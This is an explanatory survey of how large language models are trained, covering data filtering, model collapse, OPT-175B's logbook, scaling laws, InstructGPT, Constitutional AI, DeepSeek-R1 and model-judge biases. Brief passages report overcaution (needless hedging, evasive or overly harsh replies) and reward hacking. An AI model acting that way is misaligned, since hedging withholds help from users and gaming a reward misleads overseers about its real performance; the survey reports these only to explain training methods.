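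People no longer have to write even the prompt entirely by themselves. *LittleLearner* aimed for a model whose knowledge was limited to what American primary schools teach. Its grading prompts were based on the official curriculum, and a program then refined them. On two test collections, the finished filter passed almost no text above primary level, but it also rejected more than half of the suitable documents.

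*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether such grades reflect content or style. The researchers had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers shifted more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a failing score to a passing one.

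Some of this rise may be legitimate, because the prompt gives credit for clear organisation. To check the grades, the researchers had students mark 100 pages using the same prompt, with three students per page. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The pass mark was 3 on a five-point scale, so a gap that large would change many decisions. However, the researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

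The small classifier therefore learned from grades that were sometimes too generous. Its 82% score measures how well it agrees with Llama 3, not whether a teacher would agree with either model.

### Rewriting pages to get more text

Strict filters leave too little text for the largest training runs. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters like FineWeb-Edu's discard about 90% of the data, and that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length would have to go through FineWeb-Edu more than 11 times. GPT-3's developers used no source more than 3.4 times.

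Several projects, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a dataset built for such long runs, had language models reword web pages, often in the style of Wikipedia. Training text that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data. Rewording can make a badly written page usable, or give a developer a second version of a good page to train on instead of repeating the original. The facts still come from the original page, though the model may add mistakes.

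Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment points to a risk in combining filtering with rewording. If a classifier gives higher scores to text that a model has reworded, a developer who scores pages after rewording them will let in more model-written text, whether or not a model can learn anything new from it. They note that earlier projects reworded only pages that had already passed a filter, which avoids this problem.

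### The dispute over model collapse

A more general objection is that models trained on the output of other models get worse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of a model learns from text produced by the previous one, the models gradually lose information about the original data, which researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains that the loss adds up if every generation trains on the same amount of data, and that later generations cannot recover the lost information.

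To see why, suppose the "model" is a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers, and each new generation is a curve fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. The variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are, is the average squared distance from the curve's centre. The new curve's centre is the average of its 100 numbers, which fits them slightly better than the old curve's centre does, so the estimated variance comes out 1% too low on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the original. If this goes on long enough, the curve shrinks to a single point. For a language model, the equivalent would be losing rare words, facts and styles until its text all sounds alike. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the end state total collapse.

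Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that these experiments had discarded the old data at each step, whereas in practice data accumulates. They found that models tended towards collapse when synthetic data replaced the real data, but did not collapse when each generation's output was added to all the earlier data. This held for different sizes and types of model. They also proved, for a simplified model, that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

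The simplest case is a model that estimates one number, such as an average. Suppose each new batch of data adds a random error with a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the variances add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is 100 after 100 generations. If the batches accumulate, the second makes up half of the data when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and so on, so each new error counts for less. The total variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

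The same sum also shows the weakness of this reply. A model that used only the first, real batch would have an error of 1, so adding 99 batches of synthetic data made the estimate worse, though the increase in error is bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier research in which models trained on accumulated synthetic data also did worse than a model trained only on real data.

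Later work has not settled the dispute. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), a study of image generators, cites one group that found collapse even with mixed real and synthetic data, and another that argued accumulation only delays it. It also cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, which some researchers define as error that grows without limit and others as any lasting loss compared with real data. Under the second definition, accumulation does not prevent collapse even in the example above.

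These results don't imply that rewriting web pages must harm a model. In the experiments with replaced data, each model learned only from the previous model's output. In a dataset like Nemotron-CC, the model rewords pages that people wrote, so new information keeps coming in. The results are more worrying for the web itself, where nobody labels what a model wrote. Unlabeled machine-written text was a problem even before chatbots. C4 took more text from Google's patent site than from any other website, and over a tenth of those patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them.

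Old real data is easy to keep because Common Crawl still has its early snapshots. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites evidence that regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse. But new data has to come from the web, and the same paper notes that human and synthetic text there are becoming impossible to tell apart.

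## OPT-175B, a training run kept going by hand

Training the largest language models takes weeks on a thousand or more graphics cards. Machines fail, and the loss can suddenly rise for no obvious reason. Companies rarely describe how they deal with this. Meta did in 2022, when it released its engineers' 114-page logbook along with OPT-175B (short for Open Pre-trained Transformer), a model the same size as GPT-3. In about two months, the engineers replaced over 100 machines, restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and repeatedly changed its settings.

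People have since found formulas for making some of these choices in advance. But a team that trained a larger model in 2026 still had to go back to an earlier point in training 40 times.

### Three months and a thousand graphics cards

Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 graphics cards for three months, according to Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, a set of notes on talks that included one by Susan Zhang of the OPT team. The training needed about 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and each card managed about 147 trillion a second. If nothing went wrong, 1,024 cards would therefore take

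4.3 × 10²³ / (1,024 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.86 million seconds, or 33 days

This left about two months to choose the settings and test the code. The team couldn't use random search, which works well for small models, because a single full trial took a month. They mostly followed settings others had published, especially GPT-3's.

About ten false starts took up the first month. A bug in the code that split each layer's calculations between cards wasted some early runs, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook. Tests on smaller models were more useful. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile tended to make the gradients jump, so the team left those parts out. The engineers had no formal procedure for experiments and settled most questions by debate.

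### Broken machines

The final run used 992 cards at a time, eight in each of 124 machines. It lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) attribute at least 35 manual restarts to hardware failures. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. Over the whole run they replaced nearly 124 machines, many more than the number of manual restarts, so they estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Manual and automatic restarts together interrupted the run about once every 14 hours.

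The logbook's entries are short and practical, such as "We need to swap out 68." One entry, quoted in a forum thread started by nharada, records that the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add spare machines.

According to another entry, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that figure covers the whole cluster, 33 days of uninterrupted training would have cost about $2 million, and the 63 days between the first and last dates would have cost about $3.8 million. Zhang has said the run took 56 days. The reference page estimates that the cards were doing useful work 52% to 59% of the time, depending on which length is right.

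### When the loss diverged

A broken machine mainly cost time. Divergence, in which the loss rises and does not come back down, could ruin the model.

One warning sign was a steady fall in the loss scale, a number the training program used to keep small gradients from turning into zeros. OPT's weights were stored in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold positive values below about 0.00000006 or above 65,504, and many gradients are smaller than the lower limit. The program multiplied the loss by the loss scale, which made every gradient larger by the same factor, and divided the gradients by it before updating the weights. For example, a gradient of 0.00000001 would become zero, but a loss scale of 1,024 turns it into about 0.00001. If a gradient became too large for FP16, the program skipped that update and lowered the loss scale, so a scale that kept falling meant that gradients were repeatedly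 too large.

The team encountered this in run 11, its first attempt at full size. Training became unstable, and the loss scale sometimes dropped to zero. The engineers stopped and restarted the run several times, lowering the limit on gradient size, switching the activation function to ReLU, and changing how the model represented word order. They eventually abandoned run 11 and began run 12 with different settings.

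Run 12, which produced the finished model, also diverged. Zhang and colleagues settled on resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the outputs of the last layer shrank instead of growing without limit.

The original plan was to raise the learning rate from zero to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of that peak. The engineers made extra changes as problems came up. They lowered the rate by hand to stop the loss from exploding, whereas AlexNet's designers had done so when progress stalled.

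Early in training, the team also changed the gradient clipping, which limits the effect of an unusually large gradient:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, c / size of the gradient)

The gradient's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With c = 1, a gradient of size 3 shrinks to a third of that size. The team lowered c to 0.3, which shrinks the same gradient to a tenth of its original size.

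During the run, the engineers replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed only some divergences. A newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training software, kept the layer outputs smaller and ran faster.

It is hard to tell which of these changes were necessary. Lowering the learning rate had a clear effect on validation perplexity, and training recovered afterwards. But the team had no second run with the old settings to compare against, since that would have taken another month on a thousand GPUs. Some of the trouble may have come from the number format. Teague's notes describe it as an oversight that the team did not use bfloat16, another 16-bit format. Bfloat16 covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it rarely needs a loss scale. Size alone doesn't explain the trouble, because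 the team's 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter model, despite a lower peak learning rate.

### How Google's PaLM team tested the data

Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, around the same time. Its team saw roughly 20 loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss, according to *COPUS* (2026). *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reports that the spikes came at irregular intervals and that the team never found the root cause. After a spike, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, and the spike did not return at that point.

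This could mean that the skipped text was faulty. To find out, the team retrained on the batches from around a spike, starting from a different checkpoint, and no spike occurred. The PaLM researchers concluded that a spike needs a particular combination of data and weights, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) agrees that bad examples alone cannot explain the spikes. PaLM's training was deterministic, meaning that the same weights and batches always gave the same result, so going back without skipping anything would have reproduced the spike. Skipping data changed the combination, as did lowering the learning rate, which is what OPT's engineers did.

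Spikes do sometimes come from the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two at the very beginning of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated thousands of times.

Other researchers blame the optimiser. *COPUS* describes how, in Adam's formula, v (the average of squared gradients) can lag behind m (the average of the gradients) when conditions change. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1 and then jumps to 10. With Adam's usual settings, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%. After five steps, m is 4.7 but √v is only 1.2, so the weight moves almost four times as far as normal. If v keeps only 95%, as it did for OPT, √v reaches 4.8 and the step stays close to normal.

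OPT diverged anyway, so this lag cannot be the whole explanation. Molybog, Albert and colleagues, several of whom had worked on OPT, argue in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) that Adam can enter a state where its steps are large and almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. They expect this more often in deep models with large batches, which would explain why people who train small models rarely see it. Their evidence comes from four training runs at Meta, with models of 7 to 546 billion parameters.

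### Scaling laws for model and data size

Before any of these problems arise, someone has to decide how large the model should be and how much text it should read. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many small models and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

loss ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

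Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%, given enough data and training. The researchers found similar curves for data and computation, so a team could train small models to predict how well a large one would do. They also calculated how best to use a fixed amount of computation. For ten times as much computation, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

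Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training over 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the computation, both should be about 3.2 times as large. At the sizes they studied, this meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of computation to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens.

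By this rule, OPT-175B was much too large for its data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where D is the number of tokens. For 175 billion parameters and the planned 300 billion tokens, that is 3.15 × 10²³. (The earlier figure of 4.3 × 10²³ probably includes calculations that the program repeated to save memory.) If D = 20N, then

120 × N² = 3.15 × 10²³

so N is about 51 billion and D is about 1 trillion. The same computation could have trained a model less than a third as large on more than three times as much text. But the team had collected only about 180 billion tokens, so it would have needed much more data.

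Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's group had gone wrong by using the same learning-rate schedule for short and long runs. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues instead traced the difference between the two groups' results to last-layer computation that Kaplan's group had not counted, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and optimiser settings that nobody had tuned separately for each model size. If they are right, poor hand-tuning distorted Kaplan's formula, which was meant to reduce guesswork.

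### Settings that carry over from small models

Engineers cannot use scaling laws for size and data to choose a learning rate. They would like to find the best rate on a small model and use it on a large one, but in an ordinary network the best rate changes with the width of the layers. OPT's engineers found that settings from smaller models did not always work for the large one.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues addressed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. It is a set of rules for changing the starting weights, the learning rates and a few other constants as a network gets wider, so that the same basic settings remain the best ones. With Adam, the rule for the weights between hidden layers is

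learning rate for the wide network = learning rate for the narrow network × narrow width / wide width

Suppose the best rate for a network 128 units wide is 0.001. For a network 32 times wider, with 4,096 units per layer, the rule gives 0.001 / 32 = 0.00003125.

This is because each unit adds up inputs from the whole previous layer. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If all 128 inputs are 1 and every weight moves by 0.001 in the same direction, the unit's sum changes by 0.128. With 4,096 inputs, it would change by 4.096, enough to disrupt the next layer. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the change back to 0.128.

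Training pushes the weights in directions that fit the inputs, so the changes add up. If the moves were independent, many would cancel out and the total change would grow only with the square root of the width. Similarly, μP divides the Transformer's attention scores by d instead of √d because queries and keys stop being independent once training begins. It leaves the first layer's learning rate unchanged because the number of inputs there doesn't grow with the width.

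To test the method, the group narrowed the design of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from a width of 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They ran a random search for good settings on the small model, then used the settings they found to train the large one without further tuning. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. Part of the gain may have come from the new model's different way of representing word order.

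μP has limits. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not carry over reliably, and someone still has to tune the small model. Nor did models have any part in finding these rules. People worked out μP through mathematics and the scaling laws by fitting curves to experiments.

Some teams use a simpler rule based on the number of parameters. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In the team's small-scale experiments, the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A network 32 times wider but no deeper has about 1,024 times as many parameters. The square root of 1,024 is 32, so the two rules agree in this case.

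The team used 0.0008 for its smallest model, which has 0.88 billion parameters, not counting those that represent individual words. Its largest model has 376 billion by the same count but uses only 23.6 billion for each token. Applying the rule to the smallest model's value gives 0.00015 for the largest, and the team chose 0.00014.

Other choices still needed judgment. The K2 team planned a batch of 67 million tokens, close to what its competitor DeepSeek had used for a similar run. It then tested three small models, each with a scaled-down version of that batch and with one about half that size. The smaller batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. The validation loss improved by much less, and in one case got slightly worse, but the team still decided to halve the batch.

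### Large runs in 2025 and 2026

Software now handles most hardware failures. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 graphics cards, or one every three hours, but engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. Loss spikes have been harder to automate. The K2 team counted how often it had to go back more than 250 steps, which it calls a rollback:

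| Model | Training steps | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 40 | 8.9 |

The largest model was the least stable, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-parameter one. Both trained on the same batches in the same order, so neither size nor data alone explains the instability, which fits the PaLM team's conclusion.

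For the largest model, a monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and rose above 1.2 at least once, the program restarted training from a checkpoint saved just before the loss rose. People chose these thresholds by hand and had to change them whenever the normal range of the loss changed.

In one incident, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in almost the same place. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps. The run got past this point after a rollback to step 196,000. More spikes followed, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

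The K2 team deliberately gave the program no rule to stop it from retrying the same checkpoint, because repeated failures alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. Companies have since begun to give some of this monitoring to agents.

Engineers also have little time to react. The K2 team checked whether gradient size could predict a spike and found a signal only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun.

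Many spikes need no action. For its previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), the team rewound training only for wide spikes and let it continue through narrow ones. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, while the newer models, except the smallest, had many later on. The team suspects these later spikes occurred because it kept those models' learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining instead of lowering it gradually. The smallest model's learning rate fell gradually, and 91% of its spikes came early, but it also differed from the others in size and training data.

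The standard remedies for loss spikes do not always work. Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model, tried tighter gradient clipping and skipped updates that looked abnormal, but neither made much difference. The model had recovered from earlier spikes without help, but after a later one the loss did not return to its previous level.

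## InstructGPT, and how models took over the rating of answers

GPT-3 and OPT-175B learned to continue a text, and the likeliest continuation of a request isn't always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories. To change this, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank answers that its models had written. It called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

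Within three years, models were doing much of the contractors' work. They wrote tasks, and they criticised and ranked answers. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks often made raters unnecessary. People still decide what counts as good work when no program can check it.

### How OpenAI chose its contractors

OpenAI found the contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, for which the researchers wanted an average score of about 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

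Even the contractors chosen with the test agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired without it, agreed on 77.3%. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so a different contractor would have reversed many of the labels. ImageNet's team, by contrast, had collected extra votes on difficult images.

### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

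The training had three stages, and people did less in each:

| Stage | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 from contractors, 1,430 from customers | Wrote a good answer |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 from contractors, 26,584 from customers | Ranked four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

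The customers' prompts came from a web page for trying early versions of InstructGPT, where OpenAI notified customers that it might train on their prompts.

In the first stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the contractors' answers much as it had been trained on web pages. The validation loss began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a reason to stop. But raters liked the model's answers better after more passes, so the researchers ran 16.

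The rankings then served to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. It was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so one contractor could supply dozens of comparisons at once. For each pair, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

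where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the contractor preferred answer A, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers A, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were the other way round, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training therefore pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

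To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

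In the last stage, InstructGPT answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward was

reward = score − 0.02 × log(probability now / probability before)

The two probabilities are the ones that the current model and the first-stage model give to the same answer. If training has made an answer 1,000 times as probable, the program subtracts 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14. This discourages the model from drifting towards unusual text that the reward model overrates.

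Each run covered 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored them all. So in 2022 a model had already replaced the raters for this part of the work, though it was trained on their judgments. The reward model also helped the researchers choose which version of the first-stage model to keep. When two of the researchers competed to write the best introductory text for GPT-3, its scores decided the winner.

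### What InstructGPT learned from its raters

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of instructions and answers. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the result does not depend on the tastes of the people who trained it. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

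The raters' instructions also caused some of InstructGPT's faults. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had picked this up. During training, contractors put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT would usually follow a harmful request. In the final evaluation, the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead.

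### Self-Instruct, where a model writes the tasks

Contractors had written most of the prompts and all of the answers for InstructGPT's first stage. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write both. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an example answer. A program then prompted GPT-3 for new instructions, showing it eight examples at a time, six written by people and two by GPT-3. GPT-3 next wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction.

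For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the model wrote the answer first, because starting with the input skewed its examples toward one answer. For instance, when it was asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct ones. A filter dropped instructions that were too similar to earlier ones and those that mentioned images or graphs.

The collection grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was right in 54%.

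Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this data anyway. On 119 tasks it had not seen, they measured how closely its answers matched the wording of reference answers. Its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT trained on human demonstrations. Before this training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. Data with many wrong answers could help with these problems because even a wrong answer can still teach a model what an answer looks like.

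Correct answers still mattered. When a later version of InstructGPT rewrote all the answers, the model trained on them did 10% better in human ratings. OpenAI had already trained that version of InstructGPT, so some human feedback may have entered the data indirectly.

### Constitutional AI, where a model criticises and ranks

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced the human ratings of whether an answer was harmful. They wrote 16 principles for judging answers and called the list a constitution. They started with a model that had been trained on human ratings to be helpful but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

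First, the model corrected its own answers. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. A program then asked it to point out anything harmful in its reply, and it wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When asked to rewrite the reply, it advised against the idea. The program repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. A pretrained model then learned from the revised answers.

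The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without critiquing it first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second part copied InstructGPT's last two stages. The trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model compared them using a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. If the second model gave answer A a probability of 70%, 70% became the target for the reward model. These ratings by a model are called AI feedback. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

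When the rating model reasoned step by step, its ratings became overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 100%. A model trained on such ratings gave more extreme answers, so Bai and colleagues kept the probabilities between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers judged the finished model less harmful than equally helpful models trained entirely on human ratings. But the comparison favoured AI feedback, because the two groups of raters used different standards. The earlier raters had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies, while the crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. An advantage of AI feedback is that Anthropic could change the standard by rewriting a few sentences, whereas human ratings would have to be collected again.

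With too much training against the reward model, the language model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Bai and colleagues admitted they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should eventually revise them.

### DeepSeek-R1, where a program checks the answer

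A reward model can be wrong, and a model trained with it can learn to exploit its mistakes, earning a high score without doing the task well. This is called reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero on questions with known answers. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one in mathematics, and ran its code on a set of tests in programming. A second reward, with equal weight, checked only that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

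R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training program compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, leaving aside the format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the questions must be hard enough that it fails sometimes, but not always.

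The program graded 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and correct its own work, although this training included no worked examples of how to do so.

However, the model had not learned to reason from nothing. DeepSeek reported that the model's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also needed training problems whose answers could be checked, so it left out mathematical proofs.

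R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples, a reward for staying in one language, and reward models for general requests. Anthropic had used people to compare answers for helpfulness, but DeepSeek had a model, DeepSeek-V3, make these comparisons too, and used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train the reward model for helpfulness.

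DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests graded by a version of GPT-4, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on MMLU, which has fixed answers, fell from 91.0 to 90.8. DeepSeek-V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format when it compared the training answers, so part of the 17-point gain may reflect what model judges rate highly rather than what users would prefer.

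The four methods needed different kinds of human work:

| Method | What people supplied | What models or programs did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | A reward model scored answers in the last stage | Raters preferred 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion |
| Self-Instruct, 2022 | 175 tasks with answers | GPT-3 wrote 52,445 instructions, with inputs and answers | Score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 |
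| Constitutional AI, 2022 | 16 principles, 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | Models wrote 140,335 more prompts and made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons | Less harmful than models trained on human ratings, for the same helpfulness |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | Questions with answers or tests, many from exams and contests | A program graded about 5.3 million answers | AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |

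Even the tests for R1's programming questions came partly from a model. The contest websites kept their tests private, so DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek kept the tests that accepted every correct solution and caught wrong ones.

### The biases of model judges

A model that compares two answers often favours the one in a particular position, whichever answer that is. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this can shift results by 10 to 15 percentage points. The usual correction is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and to count a tie if the verdicts differ. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. When asked in both orders, it picks A twice with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% and B twice just as often. This removes the advantage of coming first, but the other 52% of comparisons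 end in ties.

Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five judges it tested preferred the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler but still gave credit for completeness, so a fixed penalty for length would not suit every judge. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that also handle images were even more easily swayed by length than by order.

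Judges may also favour their own writing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts this preference at 10% to 25% and recommends using a different model as the judge, though its figures mix measured and expected sizes. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which makes the effect hard to measure. In *Judging the Judges*, judges differed in their preferences and did not always favour their own model family.

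DeepSeek built several corrections for judging errors into R1's training. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, wrote its own answer before comparing two candidate answers, and it judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the results, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept the winning and losing answers similar in length overall. These steps don't help if the judge makes the same mistake all four times. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes, for example, that model judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

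### The labellers in Kenya

Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, OpenAI also needed people to label violent and sexual text. In the *Time* magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that about three dozen workers in Kenya did this for the outsourcing company Sama, starting in November 2021. Their labels trained a program that detects harmful text, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, these workers did not rank answers.

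The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Three of them said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, including descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful.

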